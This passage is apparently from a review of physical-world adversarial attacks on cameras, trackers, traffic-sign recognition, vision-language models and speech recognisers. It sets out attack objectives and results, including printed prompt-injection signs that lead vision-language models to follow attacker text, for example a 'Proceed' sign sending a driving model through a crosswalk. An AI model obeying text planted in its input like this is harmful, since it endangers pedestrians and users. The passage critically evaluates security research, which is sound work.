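### What happens to the pattern on the way to the model

A pattern occupies fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. For a camera with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, a flat pattern of width $W$ at distance $d$ spans about $fW/d$ pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, a patch 40 centimetres wide spans 200 pixels at 2 metres but only 44 at 9 metres. If the attacker designed the patch as a grid of 300 by 300 points, each camera pixel at 9 metres averages about 46 of those points into one colour, which removes fine detail but preserves broad shapes. Bagley and colleagues point out that software that shrinks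 the picture before passing it to the model has the same effect.

Few studies vary one condition at a time. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, using printed text that a vision-language model takes as an instruction. They put the text on objects such as a paper bag in front of a small vehicle with a camera and tested six models. The attack success rate was 81% to 99% at 1 metre and 5% to 36% at 5 metres.

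A flat pattern looks narrower when seen from the side, and at 60 degrees from straight ahead it appears half as wide. The attack by Ling and colleagues succeeded in 53% to 82% of trials at about 45 degrees, but in only 3% to 31% at 60 degrees. Only up to about 45 degrees, then, do the results support their description of the attack as highly robust to angle. At 60 degrees, their simulator had given much higher rates for most models, up to 76%, so it was a poor guide to steep angles. On a solid object, a change of angle also hides part of the pattern.

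The colour a camera records depends on both the print and the light falling on it. A red patch reflects little under weak bluish light, and glare can wash out a glossy print. In Ling and colleagues' tests, lighting mattered less than distance for printed text, since black letters on white paper keep their contrast. The success rate at night was still 55% to 97%. A pattern that relies on exact colours should suffer more, though they did not test one.

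Bagley and colleagues displayed their patches on a screen, which avoided printing errors, so they left out the non-printability penalty. They also recomputed the patch of Thys and colleagues without the penalty, expecting it to be no weaker. In purely digital tests, the recomputed patch lowered average precision only to 45, while the original lowered it to 25. Removing a restriction should make a digital attack stronger, so this suggests that results vary a good deal from one optimisation to the next.

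The lens and the camera's processor then alter the picture further by blurring, reducing noise, correcting colours and compressing. The attacker rarely knows these settings, and Bagley and colleagues note that the choice of camera can change an attack's quality significantly. Movement adds more blur. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell from between 67% and 99% when the vehicle drove on a smooth indoor floor to between 25% and 55% on uneven grass.

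### Patches that survive a change of scale

Total variation discourages speckle, but it still allows gradual blends of colour. Bagley and colleagues wanted flat areas with hard edges, which change less when a camera averages neighbouring points. At every step of the optimisation their program sorts the points of the patch into clusters called superpixels. It measures how far a point is from a cluster by

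$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance on the patch, $D_c$ is the difference in colour and $\omega$ sets the balance between them. The program then gives every point the mean colour of its cluster before testing the patch on the detector.

Earlier researchers formed the clusters once, before optimisation. Bagley and colleagues re-form them at every step, so they needed a way to pass the gradient back through the clustering. They hold cluster membership fixed during each step and give every point the average gradient of its cluster, so the whole cluster changes colour together. Points may change clusters at the next step, which moves the boundaries.

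The better of the two patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 16, compared with 25 for the patch of Thys and colleagues. Patches with fewer than 1,000 clusters had little effect. Clustering a finished patch didn't help either and left average precision at 31, so the benefit comes from optimising with the clusters in place.

The physical test used life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and showed the patches on a screen. The patch could then be changed without moving anything else, which is hard with real people and paper patches. Over distances from 2 to 9 metres and a range of angles, the new patches usually suppressed detection more than the older one, but the results jumped sharply between neighbouring distances. The detector's confidence also fell as the camera moved away from figures with no patch, so without a no-patch comparison,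 any attack would look more effective at long range.

The effect was weaker with real people. When the person moved or turned, both the new and the old patch failed in most positions. Transfer to other detectors was modest even in digital tests, where average precision was still 71 for Faster R-CNN and 78 for the largest version of YOLOv5. Bagley and colleagues also tested transfer physically, but the results "were not good enough to be reported".

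### Optimising against several models at once

Liu and colleagues addressed the transfer problem by optimising a car's texture against four detectors together. Adding up the detectors' gradients works poorly because they can cancel. If one gradient would lighten a door and another would darken it, the door stays the same.

They first chose which models to combine. For two models with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ on the same picture, they calculated the cosine similarity

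$$S=\frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. They began with the least similar pair and kept adding the model least like those already chosen. Two closely related detectors made a poor combination because they taught the optimisation nearly the same thing. Success against other models rose as the number went from two to four, and a fifth added almost nothing.

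To keep the models' gradients from cancelling each other out, they divided the texture into squares of 16 by 16 points. Within each square, they replaced the gradients with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, then added these with more weight on the models that were hardest to fool. In the simulator, the success rate against the four detectors was 77%, compared with 63% when they treated the texture as a single piece. Dividing it probably helped because two models' gradients can conflict on the door but agree on the roof.

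The loss also included a term that flattens the response to the car in the models' intermediate layers, where different detectors tend to represent cars similarly. Without this term, the attack's success rate fell by 13 points against convolutional networks and 15 against vision transformers.

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues wrapped a 1:18 model car in printed matte film and photographed it from various distances and angles. The attack succeeded 66% of the time against the four detectors used in the optimisation, 73% against convolutional networks and 71% against transformers, roughly ten points lower than in the simulator. It transferred much better than Bagley and colleagues' attack, but a texture over a whole car gives the attacker far more surface than a patch held by a person. Using a model car also avoided the dirt, haze and large-scale printing that a real one would involve.

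Studies also measure success differently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways of scoring an attack on a detector, including the fall in average precision and the share of objects the detector no longer finds at all. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence dropped below 50%, so a system that acts on weaker detections might still detect some of these cars.

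### Printed text that a model follows

A vision-language model can read, so an attacker can mislead it with written text, without using gradients. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in the model's input, for example on a sign in front of the camera, and the model treats it as an instruction from its user. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs against systems for landing a drone, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. In one example from The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* (2026), a sign with the single word "Proceed" led a driving model to go through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The sign's appearance also mattered, since small changes of content and colour turned one simulated attack from a failure into a success.

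Ling and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the system's name but could not query the system or see the user's question. In a small preliminary test, they told four models that they were called Nova and asked them to count the stoplights in a picture. All four followed an instruction written in the picture when it was addressed to Nova, and all four ignored the same instruction when it was addressed to Bob. Two followed it when it included no name.

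For the full attack, Ling and colleagues used a language model to write about 100 candidate texts and tested which ones another model could read most reliably in simulated scenes. They then used an openly available vision model to find places in the scene that such models weight heavily. In the vehicle tests, the success rate ranged from 80% to 98% across the six models, all from 2024 or earlier.

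Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested newer models with more than 200 pictures taken through smart glasses. They printed texts meant to make the model refuse its task, give a wrong direction to the exit, declare a staircase to be flat ground, or describe a person or event unfairly. The results on pictures taken in good light within 2 metres varied enormously:

| Model | Refuses the task | Wrong exit direction | Staircase called flat |
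|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% |

Most of these rates are multiples of 1 in 26, which suggests that each model was tested on about 26 pictures per task, so small differences mean little. The paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest rate in real settings, which does not match its results by task.

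Both studies tested GPT-4o, which followed the printed text in 95% of Ling and colleagues' navigation trials and in none of Li and colleagues' exit-direction trials. The tasks differed, and so did the scoring. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the target word appeared in the answer, while Li and colleagues required the model to give the wrong answer without mentioning that it came from a sign. Only Ling and colleagues' text addressed the system by name. Each success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, text and scoring method, and neither study is strong evidence about models released later.

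Li and colleagues observe that larger models tended to be more vulnerable. In the Qwen2.5 family, a wrong exit direction fooled the small model in 4% of trials and the large one in 77%. The small model may be worse at reading, which is the explanation Ling and colleagues suggest for the low attack success rates on Claude 3.5 Haiku (16% to 35% in simulation). If they are right, some apparent resistance will disappear as models get better at reading small or tilted text. But reading ability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash followed the text in more than half of the exit-direction trials yet never called the staircase flat.

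Switching the instructions from English to Chinese, French or Spanish lowered the success rate from 95% to 87–88% on GPT-4o and from 92% to 12–18% on one Llama model.

One defence is to blur text in the image before the model processes it. Blurring all text gave the best protection in Ling and colleagues' tests, but it also makes the signs that a navigation system needs unreadable. Li and colleagues blurred only text that a language model judged to be a malicious instruction. This lowered the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B on the staircase task from 100% to 15%. However, they had chosen the attack texts for their effect on the target models, and an attacker who knew about the filter would also try to make the text look harmless.

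Some attacks still use computed patterns. *PhysPatch* (2025) presents a printable patch against driving systems built on models of this kind, and optimises the patch's shape and location as well as its pattern. Such a patch takes more work to make than a sentence on a sign, but a passer-by cannot tell its purpose by reading it.

### Cost, access and the people who can see it

Attacks on images are cheap. Some of the tests above needed only a printer and a paper bag, whereas spoofing a LiDAR takes a laser and often precise timing. The low cost is one reason there are so many experiments on image attacks.

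Many of these experiments are black-box. Wei and colleagues' tables list 31 attacks on face recognition and the camera-based parts of driving, of which 13 are black-box, 17 are white-box and one is both. The black-box share is about the same in their table of LiDAR attacks, so the label alone does not distinguish image attacks from LiDAR attacks. Black-box attackers also have very different degrees of access. Some can query a commercial face-recognition service and adjust the pattern based on its output, while those in Ling and colleagues' study get no output before they put up the sign.

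The main drawback for the attacker is that people can see the pattern. Some attackers disguise it as makeup or a cartoon sticker. Li and colleagues instead wrote some instructions in a language the user might not know and printed others in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light.

An attack's visibility protects people only if someone is looking. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that autonomous systems pass what they perceive directly to planning and control with little or no human oversight. A pedestrian may notice an odd sticker on a stop sign but has no way to warn the car. The users Li and colleagues have in mind include blind people who ask their glasses whether there are stairs ahead, and who would not see the attack themselves.

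## What changes when the target is video?

Video systems combine information across frames, while single-image models process each picture separately. An action-recognition model takes in a whole clip and outputs a label such as "ironing", and a tracker joins detections from successive frames into paths. Fooling either system on one frame may therefore not change its output. An attack pattern that changes over time must also work without the attacker knowing on which frame a clip will start.

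### Attacking a clip without knowing where it begins

Software that recognises actions in live video usually uses a sliding window. It scores a run of consecutive frames for every action on its list, moves forward a few frames and scores again. It then smooths the scores over time and reports the action with the highest score. To hide an action, the attacker has to keep its score low in every window.

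*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with C3D, a classifier that reads 16 frames at a time. The attack is digital, since the attacker intercepts the video stream, but a physical attacker has the same problem of aligning the pattern with the clip. The paper compares changes computed for the same frame at different positions in the clip. Even when the positions differed by only one place, the correlation between the changes was just 0.32 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. A pattern made for one alignment therefore fits the next one poorly.

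Their solution begins with a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance that works on video the attacker has never seen. They wanted it to hide one action and leave the rest alone, since a stream full of improbable actions would attract attention. Let $T$ be the clips showing the action to be hidden, $S$ all other clips, and $Q_{c(x)}$ the model's score for the correct action in clip $x$. A neural network generates a pattern $p$ of $w=16$ frames, and its training in essence minimises

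$$\sum_{o=0}^{w-1}\Big[\lambda\sum_{x\in T}-\log\big(1-Q_{c(x)}(x+\mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\big)+\sum_{x\in S}-\log Q_{c(x)}(x+\mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\Big]$$

The first term is small when the hidden action scores low, and the second is small when every other action still scores high. $\mathrm{Roll}(p,o)$ moves the last $o$ frames of the pattern to the front. Because training covers every such shift, the attacker can loop the pattern and it will suit a window that starts on any frame.

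A pattern trained without the shifts hid the action "applying lipstick" in 84% of clips when the pattern was perfectly aligned, but in only 68% on average over all alignments. Training with the shifts raised the average to 84%, and the model still labelled about 88% of the other clips correctly. The gain was larger for the gesture of sliding the hand to the right, where the average rose from 52% to 85%.

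Li and colleagues also tried repeating one still pattern in every frame. For applying lipstick, it worked about as well as the moving pattern. For shaking hands, it hid the gesture in 71% of clips, compared with 79% for the moving pattern. They suggest that the model recognises many everyday actions mainly from how the scene looks, but relies on movement to recognise gestures. If so, an attacker has little need to vary the pattern over time when hiding an action that is recognisable from a photograph.

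### A flickering lamp

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, took the attack out of the computer. A lamp can tint a whole room but cannot paint fine detail on it, which is why they limited the pattern to one colour shift per frame. They look for the flicker $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(X_n+\mathrm{Roll}(\delta,\tau)),\,t_n\big)+\lambda\big[\beta_1D_1(\delta)+\beta_2D_2(\delta)\big]$$

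Here $X_n$ is a training clip, $t_n$ its correct action and $F$ the model's output. The loss $\ell$ falls to zero once the probability of the correct action is a set margin below that of some other action, so making the flicker any stronger does not reduce the loss further. The random shift $\tau$ changes at every step and serves the same purpose as the shifts in the earlier attack.

The other two terms limit how visible the flicker is:

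$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2,\qquad D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial t}\right\rVert_2^2+\frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2\delta}{\partial t^2}\right\rVert_2^2$$

$T$ is now the number of frames. $D_1$, which Pony and colleagues call thickness, measures the strength of the colour shifts. $D_2$, or roughness, measures how much the shift changes between neighbouring frames and how abruptly that change varies. Reducing one can increase the other. On one clip of a juggler, minimising roughness raised the average strength of the flicker from 3.0% to 7.5% of the pixel range, yet the researchers judged the smoother version less noticeable.

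The flicker attack was tested on I3D, which reads 90 frames at a time. A flicker made for one clip fooled the model every time, at an average strength of 1%. A universal flicker fooled it on 93% of clips, but at a strength of 15.5%. Adding random shifts meant the attacker didn't need to know the starting frame, but the success rate fell to 83% and the strength rose to 18%.

Strong flicker of any kind can fool a video model such as I3D. When the values of the universal flicker were shuffled across frames and colours, it still fooled I3D on 42% of clips. The unshuffled flicker's additional success comes from the order of its values, so the attack does exploit time. The same comparison weakens the evidence that the attack transfers between models. A flicker optimised on one model fooled another, R3D, on 75% of clips, but a shuffled flicker of similar strength fooled it on 58%.

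All these figures come from digital tests. For the physical version, Pony and colleagues show example videos from a room lit by a colour-changing bulb. The bulb shines at about half its maximum brightness, so the pattern can dim the room as well as brighten it. In one video, the model's label for a person ironing changes to "drawing" some time after the flicker starts, because the model's 90-frame buffer must first fill with altered frames. People can see the universal flicker, though they may not suspect an attack.

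### How a tracker keeps an object that the detector has lost

Driving software commonly uses tracking by detection, a design that *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. A detector draws a box around each object in the new frame. For every existing track, a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements, predicts the object's new position from its last position and velocity. The tracker pairs each box with the prediction it overlaps best, then uses the box to correct the track.

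The tracker uses two thresholds so that a detection error in a single frame does not add or remove an obstacle. It creates a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes one only after $R$ frames without a matching box. At 30 frames per second, the recommended values are $H=6$ (0.2 seconds) and $R=60$ (2 seconds).

To erase a car from the tracker, then, a patch must hide it from the detector for 60 frames in a row. If the patch fools each frame independently with probability $p$, it fools all 60 with probability $p^{60}$:

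$$0.9^{60}\approx 0.002,\qquad 0.98^{60}\approx 0.30$$

A patch that works in nine frames out of ten would look very strong in a study of detectors, but it would work in all 60 frames of a given two-second stretch only about twice in a thousand attempts. If the patch stays in view for ten seconds, the chance that it works throughout at least one run of 60 consecutive frames rises to only about 4%.

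Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98%, based on the rate of an attack that misses one frame in 60 (59/60). This figure is better read as a minimum. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98% rate would still fail more often than not, and the attacker would need almost 99% for an even chance.

In real video, a detector's errors are correlated from frame to frame. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the patch at nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light, so a detector that misses the car in one will probably miss it in the next. The patch's failures also cluster, for instance at a distance where the pattern blurs. Suppose the patch fools the detector in 90% of frames on average. If it works throughout nine approaches out of ten and fails throughout the tenth, it defeats the tracker with probability 0.9. If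 it instead fails in every tenth frame, it never defeats the tracker. The average over frames is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the attack defeats a tracker.

The tracker's settings also matter. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems often use smaller values of $R$ and $H$, and also tested $R=5$. A patch that fools the detector in each frame independently with probability 0.9 would fool it in all of five frames 59% of the time.

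### Attacking the track instead of the detection

Jia and colleagues proposed tracker hijacking, which uses the tracker's own error correction against it. The patch makes the detector lose the real box and report a false one slightly to the side. The attacker chooses the shift $s$ by solving

$$\max_{s}\;\mathcal{M}(b+s,\,k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{M}(b+s,\,k)\le\lambda$$

where $b$ is the real box, $k$ the existing track and $\mathcal{M}$ a matching cost that grows as the two overlap less. The limit $\lambda$ is the highest cost at which the tracker still pairs them. The false box must also overlap the patch, because a patch affects a detector most easily close to itself.

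The tracker treats the false box as the object's new position and calculates a sideways velocity from it. When the attack stops, the track has moved too far to match the real box. The old track keeps drifting for $R$ frames, and the real object has no track until the detector has found it $H$ times.

To compute the patch, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses. The first lowers the detector's confidence in the real box, and the second moves a box of the right size and class to the false position. The attacker needs the second loss only for the first frame, because after that the track moves away at the false velocity.

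In tests on 20 driving clips with the detector YOLOv3, hijacking took two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, whereas an attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. The erasing attack sometimes worked because the car carrying the camera could turn while the object was missing, and the object then reappeared away from its predicted position.

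In half the clips, the aim was to make a parked car appear to move into the lane ahead, and in the other half to make the car in front appear to move out of it. With the recommended settings, the false obstacle lasts up to two seconds, but the car in front is missing for only 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers less than 3 metres in that time, so needless braking looks like the more serious risk. These tests were digital too. Jia and colleagues computed a new pattern for each frame, which a printed patch cannot reproduce, and left physical patches to later work.

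*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) uses projected light, which can change from frame to frame, to attack Siamese trackers. These trackers follow one object by its appearance. A network compares a stored picture of the object with a region of the new frame and produces a heatmap of where the object is likely to be. Siamese trackers do not rely on a velocity estimate, so the attack by Jia and colleagues does not carry over to them.

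The attacker first works out which nearby surfaces the victim's camera can see and a projector can reach, such as walls, road and the backs of vehicles. The light pattern is then optimised only for those surfaces, using

$$L_{adv}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[L_c(I_n,p_c)-L_c(I_n,p_c^*)\big]+\lambda\big[L_r(I_n,p_r)-L_r(I_n,p_r^*)\big]$$

$L_c$ is the tracker's loss for deciding which parts of the picture belong to the object, and $L_r$ is its loss for placing the box. The labels $p_c$ and $p_r$ describe the true position, and the starred labels describe the position the attacker wants. The sum runs over the tracker's $N$ proposals for the frame. Each step changes the light to increase $L_{adv}$, which makes the true position fit worse and the false one fit better. The method also discards patterns whose effect a Kalman filter would correct. The attacker can split a large movement into several small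 ones.

The physical attack succeeded 89% of the time on average with patterns prepared in advance, and 81% when a computer generated them during the attack, at 2.5 frames per second instead of 30. Most successful attacks took between 0.3 and 3 seconds. These averages come from only nine prepared attacks and between five and eleven live ones for each tracker. Some of the rates do not match these counts, such as 71.4%, which is impossible with nine trials. Muller and colleagues tested the attack in an almost empty car park and at night on quiet streets, and they acknowledge that daylight would require a much more powerful projector.

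Later work has used simpler objects. In *FlyTrap* (2025), the attacker carries a patterned umbrella that makes the tracker's box shrink to a small part of the umbrella. This kind of tracker searches only an area around the last box that depends on the box's size, so a smaller box also narrows the next search. The box still shrank to part of the umbrella when another person walked close by. The limited search area only partly explains this, because it excludes the other person only once they are no longer close to the attacker.

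### Signs that a car remembers

A car needs to remember a traffic sign until it reaches the place where the sign applies, which may be long after the sign has left the camera's view. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues examined how this memory affects attacks on commercial cars, testing four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

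Researchers reproduced three published sticker attacks designed to hide traffic signs from detectors: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. They computed each attack against two openly available detectors, then tested it on cars using stop signs and speed limit signs. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on models the attacks had not been computed against.

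To test how long the cars kept a detected sign in memory, Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign after a minute and cleared it only once they had passed its position. An ordinary tracker would typically have dropped it within three seconds.

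With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues express this as two system-level success rates, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(f_i)^{m/n},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n},\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

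They divide the approach into $n$ stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames fooled in stretch $i$. The detector can recognise the unaltered sign from distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and $t$ is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. These values give the car $m$ chances to memorise the sign. If an attack fools half the frames in every stretch and $m=5$, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false one succeeds 97% of the time.

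Applied to the three hiding attacks, with full knowledge of the detector, the formula gives much lower rates than the average over frames:

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 42% | 85% | 89% |
| 5–10 m | 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 10–15 m | 24% | 82% | 14% |
| 15–20 m | 65% | 99% | 3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Average over frames | 57% | 87% | 48% |
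| System-level hiding (SysHA) | 7% | 45% | 5% |

Success also depends strongly on distance. RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres, but fails in nine out of ten frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car can still detect and memorise it.

SIB's hiding attack scored 12% by this measure on unfamiliar detectors, and its appearing attack scored 64%. But the commercial tests covered only hiding attacks, so they give no direct evidence that false signs would fool these cars more often.

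Memory also cannot fully explain why the hiding attacks failed. The only car they fooled was one that remembered signs, while the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the ones used to compute the stickers. The test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, which takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. By their formula, a slower approach gives the car more chances to memorise the sign, so hiding attacks might work somewhat better at normal speed.

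### Measuring how long an attack lasts

A surveillance system may detect a person in every frame and still lose track of who they are. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) attacks the identities that such systems assign to pedestrians. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) proposes causing a similar error through the attacker's own movement. If the detector kept finding everyone, the detection rate averaged over frames would hardly change under either attack.

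Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, therefore argue that studies should report whether an error persists and whether each track stays attached to the right person. They arrange testing in five stages:

1. digital tests, scored frame by frame
2. physical tests in a laboratory at short range
3. changes of distance and camera
4. persistence over time, scored by identity and by success over many frames
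5. combined visible and thermal cameras, and attacks that the wearer can switch on

Most papers cover only the early stages. Khan and colleagues found a similar gap in driving research and list a bias towards short-term evaluation among its main shortcomings.

Dela Cruz and colleagues do not give a formula for persistence, and the tracking and traffic-sign studies each measure something different. Jia and colleagues count the fewest consecutive frames an attacker must fool, which measures effort. Muller and colleagues count the frames until the box reaches its false position. SysHA estimates the chance of staying hidden for a whole approach by multiplying the rates for successive stretches as if they were independent. It can therefore underestimate that chance when an attack's successes cluster in the same approaches.

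A direct alternative is to record the longest unbroken run of fooled frames in each trial and report it with the tracker's values of $R$ and $H$. A run of 40 frames would erase an object from a tracker with $R=5$ but not from one with $R=60$. For attacks on identity, the equivalent measure would be how long the wrong identity stays attached after the attack stops.

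## How does adversarial speech survive the path from loudspeaker to microphone?

Attacks on speech unfold in time, like attacks on video, but sound behaves differently from light. Sounds from several sources add up, so an attacker can play a command in a room where someone is already talking without covering up the other speech. Each sound reaches the microphone directly and then again as echoes off the walls, and the echoes of one syllable overlap the next. Sound also goes around corners, so one loudspeaker can attack every phone in a waiting room, but the people there can hear it too. The attacker therefore needs a sound that still works after the room has distorted it and that nobody in the room recognises as a command.

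### From sound to text

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), splits each second of a recording into 50 frames. It converts each frame into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a few features that describe how strong the sound is in different frequency ranges. A neural network then processes the frames in order and, for each one, outputs a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank (meaning that no new letter begins in that frame).

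People speak far fewer than 50 letters a second, so one letter often fills several frames. To get a phrase, the software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for a blank, the frames "a a b – – b" become "abb". Many different frame sequences reduce to the same phrase $l$, and the phrase's probability is the sum over all of them:

$$P(l\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(l)}\;\prod_i y^{\,i}_{\pi_i}$$

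$\Pi(l)$ is the set of frame sequences that reduce to $l$, and $y^{\,i}_{\pi_i}$ is the network's probability for the character that sequence $\pi$ has in frame $i$. The negative logarithm of $P$ is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers minimise for the correct phrase during training. An attacker minimises the same loss for the phrase they want the device to transcribe instead.

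Hybrid systems such as Kaldi instead use a network to estimate how likely each speech sound is at each moment, then run a separate search for the most probable sequence of words. Sequence-to-sequence models such as Whisper encode the recording and then produce the text piece by piece. In all three designs, an attacker with white-box access can compute gradients from the output back to every sample of the recording.

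Carlini and Wagner looked for a change $\delta$ to a recording $x$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,L_{CTC}(x+\delta,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Here $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the peak level of the change relative to the recording's, in decibels, and $c$ sets how much weight the attack's success gets relative to quietness. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit $\tau$ and tried again, until they could find no quieter solution.

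DeepSpeech transcribed every altered recording exactly as intended in a test of ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings. The change averaged −31 decibels relative to the original recording, which puts its peak amplitude at about one thirty-fifth of the original's. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence required a louder change, averaging −20 decibels. Making it transcribe nothing required a change of less than −45 decibels.

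### Why the altered files failed when played aloud

Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples did not work through a loudspeaker. The optimisation had shrunk each change to the audio until it only just produced the false transcript, so small disturbances were enough to undo it. Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech removed the false transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make an example withstand such noise by averaging over it during optimisation, but this made the change about 10 decibels louder. Making an example survive MP3 compression increased the loudness of the change by about 15 decibels.

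For images, the coarse patterns from one-step attacks survived printing and photography better than finer ones. For speech, however, Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase, because the feature calculation and the network's many repeated steps make the output strongly non-linear in the input.

A room distorts sound much more than faint noise does. Its effect is described by the room impulse response $h$, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single click: the click itself, followed by its echoes. Any recording is in effect a long series of clicks of different strengths, and the microphone receives all their responses added together. This operation is a convolution:

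$$x_h(n)=\sum_{m}x(m)\,h(n-m)$$

An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or half a DeepSpeech frame. Reverberation is usually measured as the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. If that time is 0.4 seconds, each frame also contains fading sound from the previous 20 frames. The loudspeaker and microphone also weaken some frequencies, and background noise mixes with the signal.

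A room's acoustic response depends on its size and furniture and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are, so an attacker rarely knows it exactly beforehand. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation, optimizing the audio over many possible rooms, as image attacks do over many camera angles.

### Optimising for many rooms

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, applied this to DeepSpeech. With $\delta$ for the change, as above, their objective is

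$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H},\;w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[L\big(\mathrm{MFCC}(\tilde{x}),\,l\big)+\epsilon\lVert\delta\rVert\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \tilde{x}=\mathrm{Conv}_h\big(x+\mathrm{BPF}(\delta)\big)+w$$

The terms follow the sound on its way to the recogniser:

- $\mathrm{BPF}$ is a band-pass filter that keeps only the part of the change between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz. Loudspeakers and microphones cut off frequencies outside the range of hearing, so the attack must not depend on them. Yakura and Sakuma chose this narrower band because it suffered less distortion in their trials.
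- $\mathrm{Conv}_h$ convolves the sound with one impulse response $h$ from a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of 615. It applies to the music and the change together, since one loudspeaker plays both.
- $w$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, which stands for background noise and the noise of the equipment.
- $L$ is the recogniser's loss for the target phrase $l$, calculated from the features of the distorted sound $\tilde{x}$.
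- $\epsilon\lVert\delta\rVert$ penalises a loud change, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages everything over rooms and noise.

The experiments used two four-second music clips, a Bach cello suite and a pop song, and three target phrases of two or three words, such as "open the door". The loudspeaker stood about half a metre from the microphone. A separate test sent the sound by FM radio, which can reach many devices at once. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, DeepSpeech transcribed at least one version as the exact target phrase in all ten plays, by loudspeaker and by radio.

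This 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it would be if Yakura and Sakuma had chosen the versions beforehand. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. The loudness of the change also varied, from about 1/22 of the music's power in the best case to nearly the same power in the worst.

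In their comparison of the three techniques, none worked over the air by itself for the phrase "hello world". The filter and noise together worked without room responses, but only when the change was more powerful than the music. Adding the responses cut the power of the change by a factor of about 22 for the cello and 36 for the song. The song probably needed a quieter change because it contains singing, which already has some of the speech sounds in the target phrase.

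Twenty-five people listened to each of the six clips. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, such as the music seeming fuzzy, but nobody heard the phrase. Even when given a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most 8% picked the right one.

### Attacking a room without visiting it

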